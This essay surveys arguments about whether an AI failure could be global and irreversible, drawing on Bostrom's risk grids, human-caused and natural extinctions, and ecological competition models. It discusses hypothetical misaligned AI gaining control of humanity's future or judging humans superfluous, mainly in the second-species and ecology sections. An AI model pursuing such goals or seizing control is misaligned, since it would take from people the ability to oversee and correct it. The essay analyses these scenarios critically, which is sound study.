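# Why the Global Reach and Permanence of an AI Failure Matter to Arguments About Catastrophic Risk

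## What makes a catastrophe global and irreversible

Some researchers and philosophers argue that a failure of artificial intelligence (AI) could differ in kind from earlier technological failures because it could permanently harm all of humanity, or all life on Earth. Most known historical losses were narrower. The dodo, a flightless bird that lived only on Mauritius, died out in the seventeenth century, within about a hundred years of Dutch sailors first landing there. That loss was permanent, but it was limited to one species on one island, and other life continued. In the worst scenarios for AI, no country or later generation would escape the harm and be able to start again.

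The argument usually concerns a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI hazards, distinguish this from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm. Many versions of the argument also assume a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gives an early example of both in *Existential Risks*. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the whole solar system into a computer for the job, killing the person who asked. The harm requires no malice, because it comes from a very powerful machine following its instruction in a way nobody wanted.

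### Bostrom's two grids

To say how such an outcome differs from an ordinary disaster, Bostrom measured every risk on three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer, and probability is the best current estimate that the thing will happen. The first two make a grid of six cells. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them for good, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. Permanent severe brain injury is therefore terminal for one person, and so is a lifetime prison sentence. Bostrom filled the cells with these examples:

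| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The last cell holds existential risks, which threaten to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become, and an existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The neighbouring cell, global and endurable, includes much worse events than its mild example. Bostrom put a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style empire there. Either would be terminal for a great many individuals and for whole persecuted peoples, but humanity could eventually recover.

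Ageing exposes a gap in this grid. It kills people everywhere, so it looks both global and terminal, yet humanity carries on because each generation replaces the last. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this puzzle led Bostrom to add generations to the scope axis. In the fullest version of the grid, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, renamed intensity "severity" and lengthened both axes. Scope now runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational (numerous generations) to pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which covers death and any permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential risk has to be at least pan-generational and at least crushing. These are minimums because Bostrom could conceive of something worse, either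 a harm that also destroys the potential for intelligent life across our part of the universe or a fate worse than death.

The Black Death shows how demanding this standard is. The plague killed about a third of Europe and perhaps a tenth of everyone then alive, but humanity could endure it. It never reached the Americas, and European societies kept functioning and their populations later recovered. Bostrom listed it with the world wars and Chernobyl among disasters that are, for the species as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he acknowledged the tragedy for the people such events strike. His classification rests on the narrower claim that the plague did not determine humanity's long-term fate. A much deadlier plague might not have done so either, as long as enough survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew this distinction when he compared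 a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone.

A plague on that scale counts as a global catastrophe. Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of serious harm across the world, whether or not recovery is possible. Writers set very different thresholds for it. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set theirs at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*. Grey and Segerie require harm to about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today, and reserve the word "catastrophic" for disasters that allow eventual recovery. The thresholds also differ in whether they count deaths or everyone affected, and neither number measures permanence.

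### Reach and permanence come apart

Putting generations on the same axis as countries created a new confusion. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) objects that personal, local and global describe how far a harm spreads in space, whereas the generational steps describe how long it lasts. The number of people a harm affects at a given moment can vary independently of the number it affects over time.

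Harms can be local or global and temporary or permanent, and every combination occurs. Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, was local and temporary. If rising seas submerge the Maldives, the loss will be local and, for practical purposes, permanent, like the extinction of the dodo. A survivable germline mutation begins in one person and can pass to descendants indefinitely. Torres's example of a global but temporary harm is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which he says caused a volcanic winter of six to ten years. The thinning of the ozone layer was also global, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible.

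Severity also varies independently of reach and permanence. The loss of the dodo is pan-generational for humans as well as for the bird, since every future generation of humans will live without dodos, but hardly anyone feels that loss.

Arguments about AI risk need separate evidence for global reach and for permanence. Showing that a single faulty model runs in every country establishes reach, but it does not show that the damage will last. Conversely, a wrong diagnosis that kills one patient does irreversible harm without global reach.

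### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

"Existential catastrophe" covers outcomes that have little in common except permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three of them in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and insist that evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. It needs the most argument, because people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki lay out the steps a typical story would need:

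- An AI-driven process has dangerous effects in the real world.
- The effects spread widely.
- Attempts to intervene fail.
- Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
- Preservation and recovery fail as well.

Each transition from one condition to another needs its own evidence. For example, if nobody could have children, humanity would not yet be extinct, and concluding that it would die out requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

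Unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. Bostrom thought that humanity would probably rebuild eventually after a thermonuclear war that wrecked civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. He suggested a few possible obstacles: the permanent destruction of some critical resource, an irreversible decline of the human gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that the world cannot unlearn. Grey and Segerie regard unrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable.

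Permanent disempowerment is a state in which humans survive but have permanently lost their influence over the future. It might arrive without any acute disaster, as people hand over one consequential decision after another and then lose the means of taking them back. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who can still replace the systems, overrule them or revise the arrangement have kept their influence. But because disempowered people could still live long and prosperous lives, a threshold based on deaths or financial losses could miss this outcome. Doubting that AI will cause extinction is therefore not an argument against disempowerment, and a plausible story about gradual dependence lends little support to a forecast that everyone will die.

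All three outcomes rely on the idea of permanence, which is harder to define than it seems. Irreversibility here means that there is no realistic way to restore what was lost. A stricter reading would make the word useless, because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity. Her more serious example is a worldwide dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, with around a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Strictly speaking, nothing has been permanently lost, since the best future is still possible. Greaves nonetheless thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, because it shifts so much probability from good futures to terrible ones. If the dictatorship were overthrown, she would call that a second event, as good as the first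 was bad.

Someone living shortly after such a takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent. Torres also notes that a literal reading of "permanent" would exclude a civilisation that was crippled for a billion years and then recovered. Any claim that a catastrophe is irreversible is therefore a forecast about whether recovery will come, and should be scrutinised as one.

### Why trial and error fails

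Permanence also undermines the usual way of managing danger, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. Bostrom observed that our institutions and instincts developed around hazards that people had met many times, such as dangerous animals, epidemics and car accidents. These hazards always left somebody to investigate and change the rules. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors."

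If everyone is dead, nobody is left to learn from the failure. Survivors of an unrecoverable collapse, or citizens of a permanently disempowered society, might understand exactly what went wrong but could not use that knowledge. Torres treats annihilation and unrecoverable survival alike on this point, since recovery is by definition impossible in both.

Bostrom's alternative was foresight and a willingness to bear the burden of preventive action before the danger has been demonstrated. In his 2013 paper, he conceded that precautions would have to be "sufficiently right the first time", that few institutions can meet that standard, and that poor attempts to do so could backfire. Speculative fears can serve as a pretext for oppressive security bureaucracies or curbs on civil liberties, and the net effect might be to increase existential risk.

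The claim rules out learning only from the final catastrophe, so people may still learn from smaller events of the same kind. Small meteor strikes, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. Bostrom granted this but added that most serious existential risks have no precedent of any kind. Whether trial and error fails therefore depends partly on how closely the milder cases resemble the terminal one. For AI, those who think humanity gets only one attempt disagree about that resemblance with those who expect useful warnings.

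### Whose survival counts

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in Bostrom's 2002 definition causes a particular problem for AI, because on a plain reading it includes a misaligned AI built on Earth. Torres illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which engineers upload a religious extremist's mind to a supercomputer. The mind copies itself into a large population, and the copies, which share its beliefs and think far faster than people do, make themselves superintelligent. They destroy humanity, then colonise the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and its potential has arguably never been greater, so under the 2002 wording no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction and adds that Bostrom himself treats such an outcome as existential, which suggests that the wording is at fault.

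Defining the catastrophe in terms of *Homo sapiens* instead produces the opposite error. Humans might evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would then be no reason to grieve. Bostrom kept the broad phrase for this sort of reason, but in 2013 he specified that what is at stake is the potential for *desirable* development. This rules out some AI successors, such as a rich civilisation of machines with no conscious experience, which would count as a failure on his account. Greaves holds that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. In her view, it is perhaps not a catastrophe even if they lack sentience, provided they create great numbers of other beings whose lives go well.

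These answers depend on what one values, and people are unlikely to agree soon. A definition that lists human extinction alongside other permanent and drastic losses would at least close the loophole in Torres's story, provided that "human" includes descendants who develop from humanity and excludes machines that kill it off. The extinction would then count as a catastrophe whatever those machines achieved afterwards.

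With the terms fixed in this way, the claim that AI failure is exceptional breaks down into four questions, which apply equally well to a shipwreck or an asteroid:

1. How far did the harm reach, or how far could it reach, across people, species and generations?
2. How badly did it affect each of them?
3. Is there any realistic way to restore what was lost?
4. Could anyone learn from the failure and try again?

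Extinction was a total and irreversible loss for the dodo, which had no second chance. The people who wiped it out had many more chances to avoid causing an extinction, with other species.

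## Animal extinctions caused by humans

The dodo's extinction came late in a much longer series of losses. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa across the rest of the world, most of the largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats. Palaeontologists call such animals megafauna, usually defined as species with an adult weight above about 45 kg. Some writers on AI risk rely on this history because it seems to be a case of one unusually capable species displacing many others. How well it supports their arguments depends on whether humans caused the extinctions, and how.

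### What died out, and when

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived, including three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros and the common hippopotamus. Losses fell quickly at smaller sizes, with very few mammal species of 1 to 9 kg dying out and almost no losses among plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates. No other extinction event in the past 66 million years shows such a strong bias towards large animals.

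Worldwide, about two-thirds of the genera of mammals over 44 kg vanished, and half of the species, according to *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*. (A genus is a group of closely related species.) The continents fared very differently:

| Region | Main period of loss (years ago) | Share of megafauna lost |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 60,000 to 40,000 | Nearly 90% of land species over 44 kg |
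| South America | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 | 80% of genera |
| North America | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 | 69% |
| Europe and northern Asia | 60,000 to 5,000, varying by region | 37% |
| Africa | Longer and more gradual | 25% |

The dates come from Svenning and colleagues. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* gives the Australian share, and *Regional patterns of postglacial changes in the Palearctic mammalian diversity* gives the other shares. Because some of these figures count species and others count genera, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Many islands lost their large animals even later, including Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

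A popular explanation for Africa's light losses is that humans evolved there, so the animals had a very long time to adapt as hunters slowly became more skilled, whereas Australian and American animals met skilled hunters with no preparation. Svenning and colleagues consider this plausible but cannot say what the adaptation consisted of. They also mention the possibility that Africa's most vulnerable species had already died out. The continent's largest plant-eaters and its big carnivores were declining long before *Homo sapiens* appeared, perhaps under pressure from earlier human relatives. If so, the animals living in Africa today are partly those that survived earlier hunting.

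### Humans or climate

Svenning and colleagues think climate accounts for very little of this loss, even though the last ice age ended during the same period. Many earlier ice ages had come and gone, some harsher than the last, and the large animals had survived them all. Europe had elephants or their relatives continuously for 18 million years and North America for 16 million, until both lost them within roughly the last 10,000 years.

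The timing of the extinctions also counts against climate as the cause. Researchers can track the abundance of large plant-eaters by counting the spores of dung fungi in layers of sediment. In Australia the spores dwindle about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. At several North American sites they dwindle between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold spell that has been blamed for the extinctions. Horses died out in North America but thrived when people brought them back, so the continent had not become unfit for them.

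Statistical comparisons also favour humans over climate as the cause. In Sandom and colleagues' global analysis, the history of human settlement explained 64% of the regional variation in the severity of losses, while the best climate model explained 20%. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living species to reconstruct past population sizes and found declines in 91% of them. These declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and matched the spread of humans better than they matched changes in climate.

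The cause of these extinctions is still disputed, however. *Destructive by nature?* cites two recent detailed modelling studies, one of which attributes them to climate and the other to humans. Archaeologists have found few sites where people demonstrably killed these animals, and none so far in Australia or New Guinea. Svenning and colleagues reply that such sites rarely survive. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* (Saltré, Chadoeuf and colleagues, 2019) links the extinctions in south-eastern Australia to climate and people acting together. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the South American evidence inconclusive. The researchers who attribute the extinctions to humans are also a small, connected group. Svenning worked on both the 2014 analysis and the 2024 review, and his co-authors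 on the review include the researchers who led the genome study and the modelling study that found humans responsible.

Human activity explains the global pattern of large-animal extinctions better than climate does. It is hard to explain by climate alone why the extinctions happened at such different times in different places and why small animals were spared. Climate is an especially poor explanation in New Zealand, where the giant flightless moas died out thousands of years after the ice age. There is much less evidence about how any one continental species died out.

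Hunting is the most likely way humans caused these extinctions, because introduced dogs, new diseases and altered habitats would not have singled out the largest species. Large animals breed slowly and cannot easily replace their losses. The declines took many thousands of years across whole continents, so Svenning and colleagues reject an older theory that people swept through North America in a "blitzkrieg". South American sites with butchered megafauna span about 10,000 years. A herd that loses slightly more animals each year than it can replace will eventually disappear, possibly without any single generation of hunters noticing the decline.

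### The Neanderthals

It is still unclear why Neanderthals disappeared, though their intelligence makes them the most tempting case to compare with AI. They lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years and disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had arrived. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into four groups, which can overlap: chance and decline in small populations, environmental change, competition, and interbreeding. Through interbreeding, small groups of modern humans who arrived repeatedly could have absorbed the Neanderthals into a larger population without defeating them.

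Neanderthals were already in a weak position. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that their range had shrunk and then expanded again from a small base, which left them genetically very similar to one another before they died out. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports no good evidence of direct fighting, although the presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. The two species also partly merged, and people outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. This is the only case here that involved two intelligent species, and it is also the one where it is hardest to show that superior intelligence decided the outcome.

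### The gorilla problem and the second species

In the simplest version of the analogy, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) asks readers of *Defining Intelligence* to imagine being a gorilla and asking, "Should my ancestors have produced humans?" From the gorilla's point of view, it was probably not a good idea. Russell later called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible*. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an AI Impacts web page that collects versions of the argument and objections to them, quotes him describing the problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves.

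The reasoning has three steps:

1. Humans displaced other species because they were more able. Hatred had nothing to do with it, and where people and animals wanted the same land, people usually got it.
2. AI systems may come to surpass humans in the abilities that made this possible.
3. Humans may then be displaced in their turn.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives the fullest statement and calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work.) He recognised that the short version rests on vague intuitions, so he replaced it with four claims. He argues that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four come true:

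- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with human ones.
- They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

Ngo is most confident of the first claim and then of the fourth. The restatement usefully makes the argument easier to attack. In the animal version, we can assume goals and autonomy because every animal already tries to stay alive and feed itself. For an AI, someone has to show where they come from, and Ngo draws the evidence from AI training rather than from animal extinctions. Ngo argues that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, that human wishes are too complex to specify, and that the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

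Ngo also stops short of concluding that humans would go extinct. Gorillas are still alive, but their survival depends mostly on human decisions. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in the wild, while its domesticated descendants flourished in enormous numbers under conditions set by farmers. If AI displaced humans in either of these ways, humans would be permanently disempowered.

Even sympathetic writers treat the analogy only as a prompt for thought. Joe Carlsmith likes the line that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, but calls the reasoning "very far from airtight logic". The AI Impacts page that quotes him lists several reasons for doubt. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic but have no power. Human dominance may also owe less to individual brains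 than to culture, which lets people store what they learn and pass it on.

Humans' large advantage in ability made the megafauna extinctions possible, but it did not determine which species died out. Voles survived, even though they were no closer to humans in intelligence than mammoths were. An animal's fate depended much more on whether people wanted to eat it and how fast it could breed.

### Competition without an attack

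Mammoths most probably died out because people killed them. The analogy with AI does not depend on killing, though, because one species can also drive another extinct by competing with it for resources. Ecologists typically show this with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s.

Suppose that populations A and B live on the same resources. Either one, living alone, would grow to 100 (in thousands, say) and then level off, so 100 is the carrying capacity of both. Their growth follows two equations:

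growth of A = r × A × (1 − (A + 1.5 × B) / 100)

growth of B = r × B × (1 − (B + 0.5 × A) / 100)

The letter r stands for a population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, which here is 10% a year for both A and B. The numbers 1.5 and 0.5 are the competition coefficients. Each member of B uses up as much of what A needs as 1.5 members of A would, while each member of A uses up only half as much of what B needs as a member of B would.

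Start with 99 of A and 1 of B. For A, the total pressure is 99 + 1.5 = 100.5, slightly above the ceiling of 100, so A begins to shrink by a tiny amount. For B the pressure is only 1 + 49.5 = 50.5. It has about half its room left and grows at nearly 5% a year. Carried forward, the equations give these numbers:

| Year | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 50 | 89 | 11 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 150 | 5 | 95 |
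| 200 | Less than 1 | More than 99 |

A declines because it fails to replace itself; neither equation represents fighting. Once B passes about 67, A keeps shrinking however small it gets. As long as some of B are present, the starting numbers affect how quickly this happens but not the result. A loses only a tenth of its population in the first fifty years, so an observer might easily conclude that the two could coexist.

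The result depends on the coefficients, however. If the 1.5 were 0.9, A would level off at about 18 and B at about 91, and they would share the territory indefinitely. A dies out in this example only if each member of B takes more from A than another member of A would. The model also doesn't allow A to regulate B, find a new food source or switch B off, which are the responses that people would hope to make to a dangerous AI.

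Nobody has measured such a coefficient for humans and AI, and it is not obvious what one would count. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose to make ecological reasoning about AI more exact with tools from theoretical ecology. According to the abstract, they derive three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate the method, then discuss the limits of their analysis and how it could improve AI governance. Such indicators could at least turn a loose comparison into something people can check. It is unknown whether they predict anything, because ecologists can test their models on real populations, but there is no record of AI systems displacing people to test these indicators against.

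### The case for cooperation

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues dispute the biology behind the analogy. They deny that superior intelligence is the key cause when one species eliminates another. Their counterexample is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, which changed the atmosphere and is thought to have contributed to a mass extinction. Many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than the plants. The researchers add that species depend on one another rather than forming a hierarchy with a winner at the top, and that natural selection very often favours cooperation.

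By their account, one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the environment. They find that AI currently does none of these. People supply its energy, chips and raw materials, it cannot hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. A superintelligence would presumably understand that it needed people, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity.

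Their point about intelligence is right, and it fits the voles, but it weakens the conclusion less than they suppose. The Devonian plants had no intelligence or hostile intent, and they still helped to kill off a large share of life on Earth. An AI, likewise, need not be highly intelligent or hostile to be dangerous. The argument doesn't need to rank species by intelligence, as long as AI systems and people come to need the same resources and the AI systems are better placed to get them. Whether an AI would seek resources in the first place depends on its goals.

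Richards and colleagues write that a superintelligent AI might perhaps decide that humans were superfluous or a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and the building of data centres were all fully automated. They think such an economy is a long way off, partly because robotics was developing much more slowly than software, and they expect each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene. The disagreement is therefore about whether that automation will come and whether people will use those chances, and ecology cannot settle either question.

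Their appeal to mutual dependence is weaker. Prehistoric hunters relied on large animals for food and painted them on cave walls, and Svenning and colleagues observe that this importance seems to have harmed the animals. A superintelligence might well have more foresight than a band of hunters. Even so, depending on people would give it a reason to keep them only while they are useful. It would have no particular reason to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still control them.

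### Where the comparison breaks down

Russell concedes that the gorilla analogy is not exact, because gorillas did not consciously design humans. People are building AI on purpose, and they have control that mammoths never had over human evolution. They can choose what to build, test it before release and decide not to go ahead. How much this control helps depends on whether developers can give a system the goals they intend, which Ngo doubts.

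A second large difference is that AI systems depend on human infrastructure, which for now strongly favours people. Humans arriving in Australia could live off the land, whereas an AI system needs power stations, chip factories and a worldwide supply chain, all run by people. This protection would weaken as spreading automation reduced that dependence.

The competition model also assumes a drive to survive and reproduce, which natural selection gave every animal. AI systems get their aims from training, which may or may not produce a similar drive. In the worked example, B needed a century to overtake A, whereas software can be copied almost instantly. The forum essay *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* suggests, as a reason for hope, that people might adapt to AI as African animals adapted to the humans they evolved alongside. Those animals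 had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and some may not have managed it.

The dodo and the large mammals died out one species at a time, often over centuries or millennia, while most other life survived. These extinctions are a reasonable precedent for the loss of a single species, such as our own, but they give little support to the stronger claim that a misaligned AI might destroy all life.

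Some local extinctions could be reversed. People successfully reintroduced muskoxen to Eurasia after they had disappeared there, because herds had survived elsewhere. A harm that reached every human population at once would leave no unaffected population to help with recovery. Global reach and permanence are separate in principle, but this connects them in practice.

Humans eventually changed their behaviour towards some of the surviving animals. Europe's bison have increased by more than 16,000% since the early 1960s and its grey wolves by more than 1,800%, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance among people living nearby. Losses continue elsewhere, and about 47% of the world's remaining mammal species over 10 kg are threatened with extinction.

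## Natural mass extinctions and the odds they imply for humanity

Natural disasters have occasionally destroyed far more life than human hunters did. In a mass extinction, a large share of the world's species dies out within a geologically short time. Geologists recognise five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, all long before humans existed. They are the best evidence of what a planet-wide catastrophe does to life. Together with the age of our species, they let us estimate roughly how likely a natural disaster is to wipe out humanity.

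### The end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions

The most severe of the five mass extinctions came at the end of the Permian period, and the most recent, which killed the dinosaurs, came at the end of the Cretaceous.

| | End-Permian | End-Cretaceous |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 252 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| Main cause | Volcanic eruptions in Siberia | An asteroid about 10 km across |
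| Species lost | 80–96% in the sea, about 70% on land | About 75% overall |
| Well-known victims | Trilobites, most therapsids (the group that gave rise to mammals) | All dinosaurs except birds, ammonites |
| Survivors | A few therapsids, early relatives of crocodiles and dinosaurs | Birds, mammals, crocodiles, turtles |
| Return to earlier species numbers | 1 to 8 million years, longer for some groups | Several million years |

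The figures for Permian losses come from *A diverse diapsid tooth assemblage from the Early Triassic*, and the Permian recovery times come from *Thallium Isotopes Across the Smithian‐Spathian Boundary*.

The Siberian eruptions gave off carbon dioxide, sulphur and other gases. According to *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*, the sea then warmed drastically, turned more acidic and lost oxygen over wide areas. Shallow water became lethally hot while deeper water had too little oxygen, so animals that escaped one danger faced the other. *The great catastrophe* adds that these stresses made each other worse, since heat raises an animal's need for oxygen. Researchers have found no convincing evidence of an asteroid impact at this date.

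The Cretaceous asteroid struck what is now Mexico. Dust and sulphur blocked the sunlight, plants and plankton stopped growing, and food chains collapsed. Volcanoes may have contributed here too. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that eruptions in India had already stressed the global environment.

The end-Permian extinction unfolded much more slowly than the asteroid disaster, which did its worst damage within hours to years. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* estimates that the end-Permian marine crisis lasted only about 61,000 years, and the crisis among land vertebrates in South Africa's Karoo Basin about a million. An intelligent species could have studied the end-Permian disaster for thousands of generations, though it might still have been powerless to stop the eruptions.

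Success before a mass extinction gave a group little protection. Therapsids were the dominant large land animals of the late Permian, yet only three of their 41 genera in the Karoo are known to have survived. Reptiles from the branch that includes crocodiles and dinosaurs took over many of their roles. When the dinosaurs later lost their dominance, the mammals that replaced them were descendants of the few surviving therapsids.

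Researchers disagree about how slowly life recovered from the end-Permian extinction, partly because they measure different things. *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, an interview with the palaeontologists Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen, cites a rich community of fish, molluscs and arthropods that lived in southern China only a million years after the extinction. On that evidence, ecosystems rebuilt almost as fast as they did after the Cretaceous. *Palaeoecology of the Hiraiso Formation* describes the gap between extinction and full recovery as the longest of any mass extinction. *The main stage of recovery after the end-Permian mass extinction* reports that seafloor communities had not fully recovered before the end of the Middle Triassic, roughly 15 million years after the extinction. These findings are compatible, because one thriving community is good evidence that recovery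 had begun but doesn't show when it was complete.

Life recovered both times, but none of the lost species came back. Humanity is a single species, so a later recovery of other life would not restore it. The mass extinctions are a good precedent for one part of the argument about AI, that a single cause can destroy species everywhere at once. They give little support to the claim that nature would not recover after an AI takeover, because enough life survived even the worst of them to repopulate the seas and continents.

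### Organisms that changed the planet

Unlike living things, volcanoes and asteroids don't multiply, compete or use resources, which makes them poor models for a misaligned AI. Bacteria, which do all three, caused one of the largest changes the planet has undergone.

About 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had held almost none. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and volcanic gases reacted with the oxygen and removed it, until cyanobacteria produced it faster than these reactions could remove it. Oxygen is poisonous to many organisms that evolved without it. It probably also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, which may have helped cause a severe ice age.

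The rise of oxygen in Earth's early atmosphere, which popular accounts often call the first great mass extinction, may plausibly have killed a huge number of microbes, but no one has demonstrated it. Microbes rarely leave fossils that identify their species, so researchers infer a die-off from the chemistry of old rocks and from oxygen's effect on oxygen-intolerant microbes today. The change also took many millions of years, which gave microbes time to adapt or retreat, and descendants of the oxygen-intolerant kinds still thrive in mud, deep rock and animal guts. The reach and permanence of the change are much better established. It altered the whole atmosphere, and oxygen never permanently returned to its former trace level.

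The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is a present-day example of a single organism harming a great many species. It infects the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders. These animals take in water and salts through their skin, so a heavy infection can upset the salts in their blood enough to stop the heart. The fungus probably originated in East Asia, where many amphibians tolerate it, and people spread it around the world by trading live animals.

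In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and an international team attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to chytrid fungi, including 90 species presumed extinct. Other researchers challenged the evidence, because for many species nobody had tested for the fungus while the animals were disappearing. But field biologists watched it kill whole populations in Central America and Australia, so the dispute is only about the size of the toll.

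An epidemic usually dies down as its victims become scarce. This fungus can keep infecting the last members of a vulnerable species because it also lives on species that tolerate it. Such cases are unusual. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Some amphibian populations are recovering, and a few species survive mainly in captivity. People also learned from the episode, and in 2016, after a related fungus began killing salamanders in Europe, the United States restricted imports of 201 salamander species to keep it out. Amphibians could not take these measures themselves. They depended on humans, who were immune to the disease and willing to help, but no other species could do the same for humanity.

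### What 200,000 years of survival imply

These cases are evidence of what can happen, but they give no direct estimate of how often it might happen to humans. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can observe its rate, and adding up known hazards would miss the unknown ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by starting from the fact that humans still exist. The background extinction rate is the yearly chance that a species dies out from natural causes. If that chance were high, our species would probably have died out long ago.

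Call the yearly chance of extinction m, and suppose that it stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − m. The chance of getting through t years in a row is that number multiplied by itself t times:

chance of surviving t years = (1 − m)^t

Fossils from Ethiopia date *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, or about 0.0000006. That is less than one in a million, so a rate this high is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. If the yearly chance were 1 in 87,000, our chance of surviving would be about 10%, which would make us lucky, but not astonishingly so. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

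The 10% is the chance of surviving so long if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. The latter would also depend on how plausible such a risk seemed beforehand.

The limit becomes stricter if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival a 10% chance | Yearly risk that makes it a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
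| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row needs more caution than the first, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years and only the wider lineage survived.

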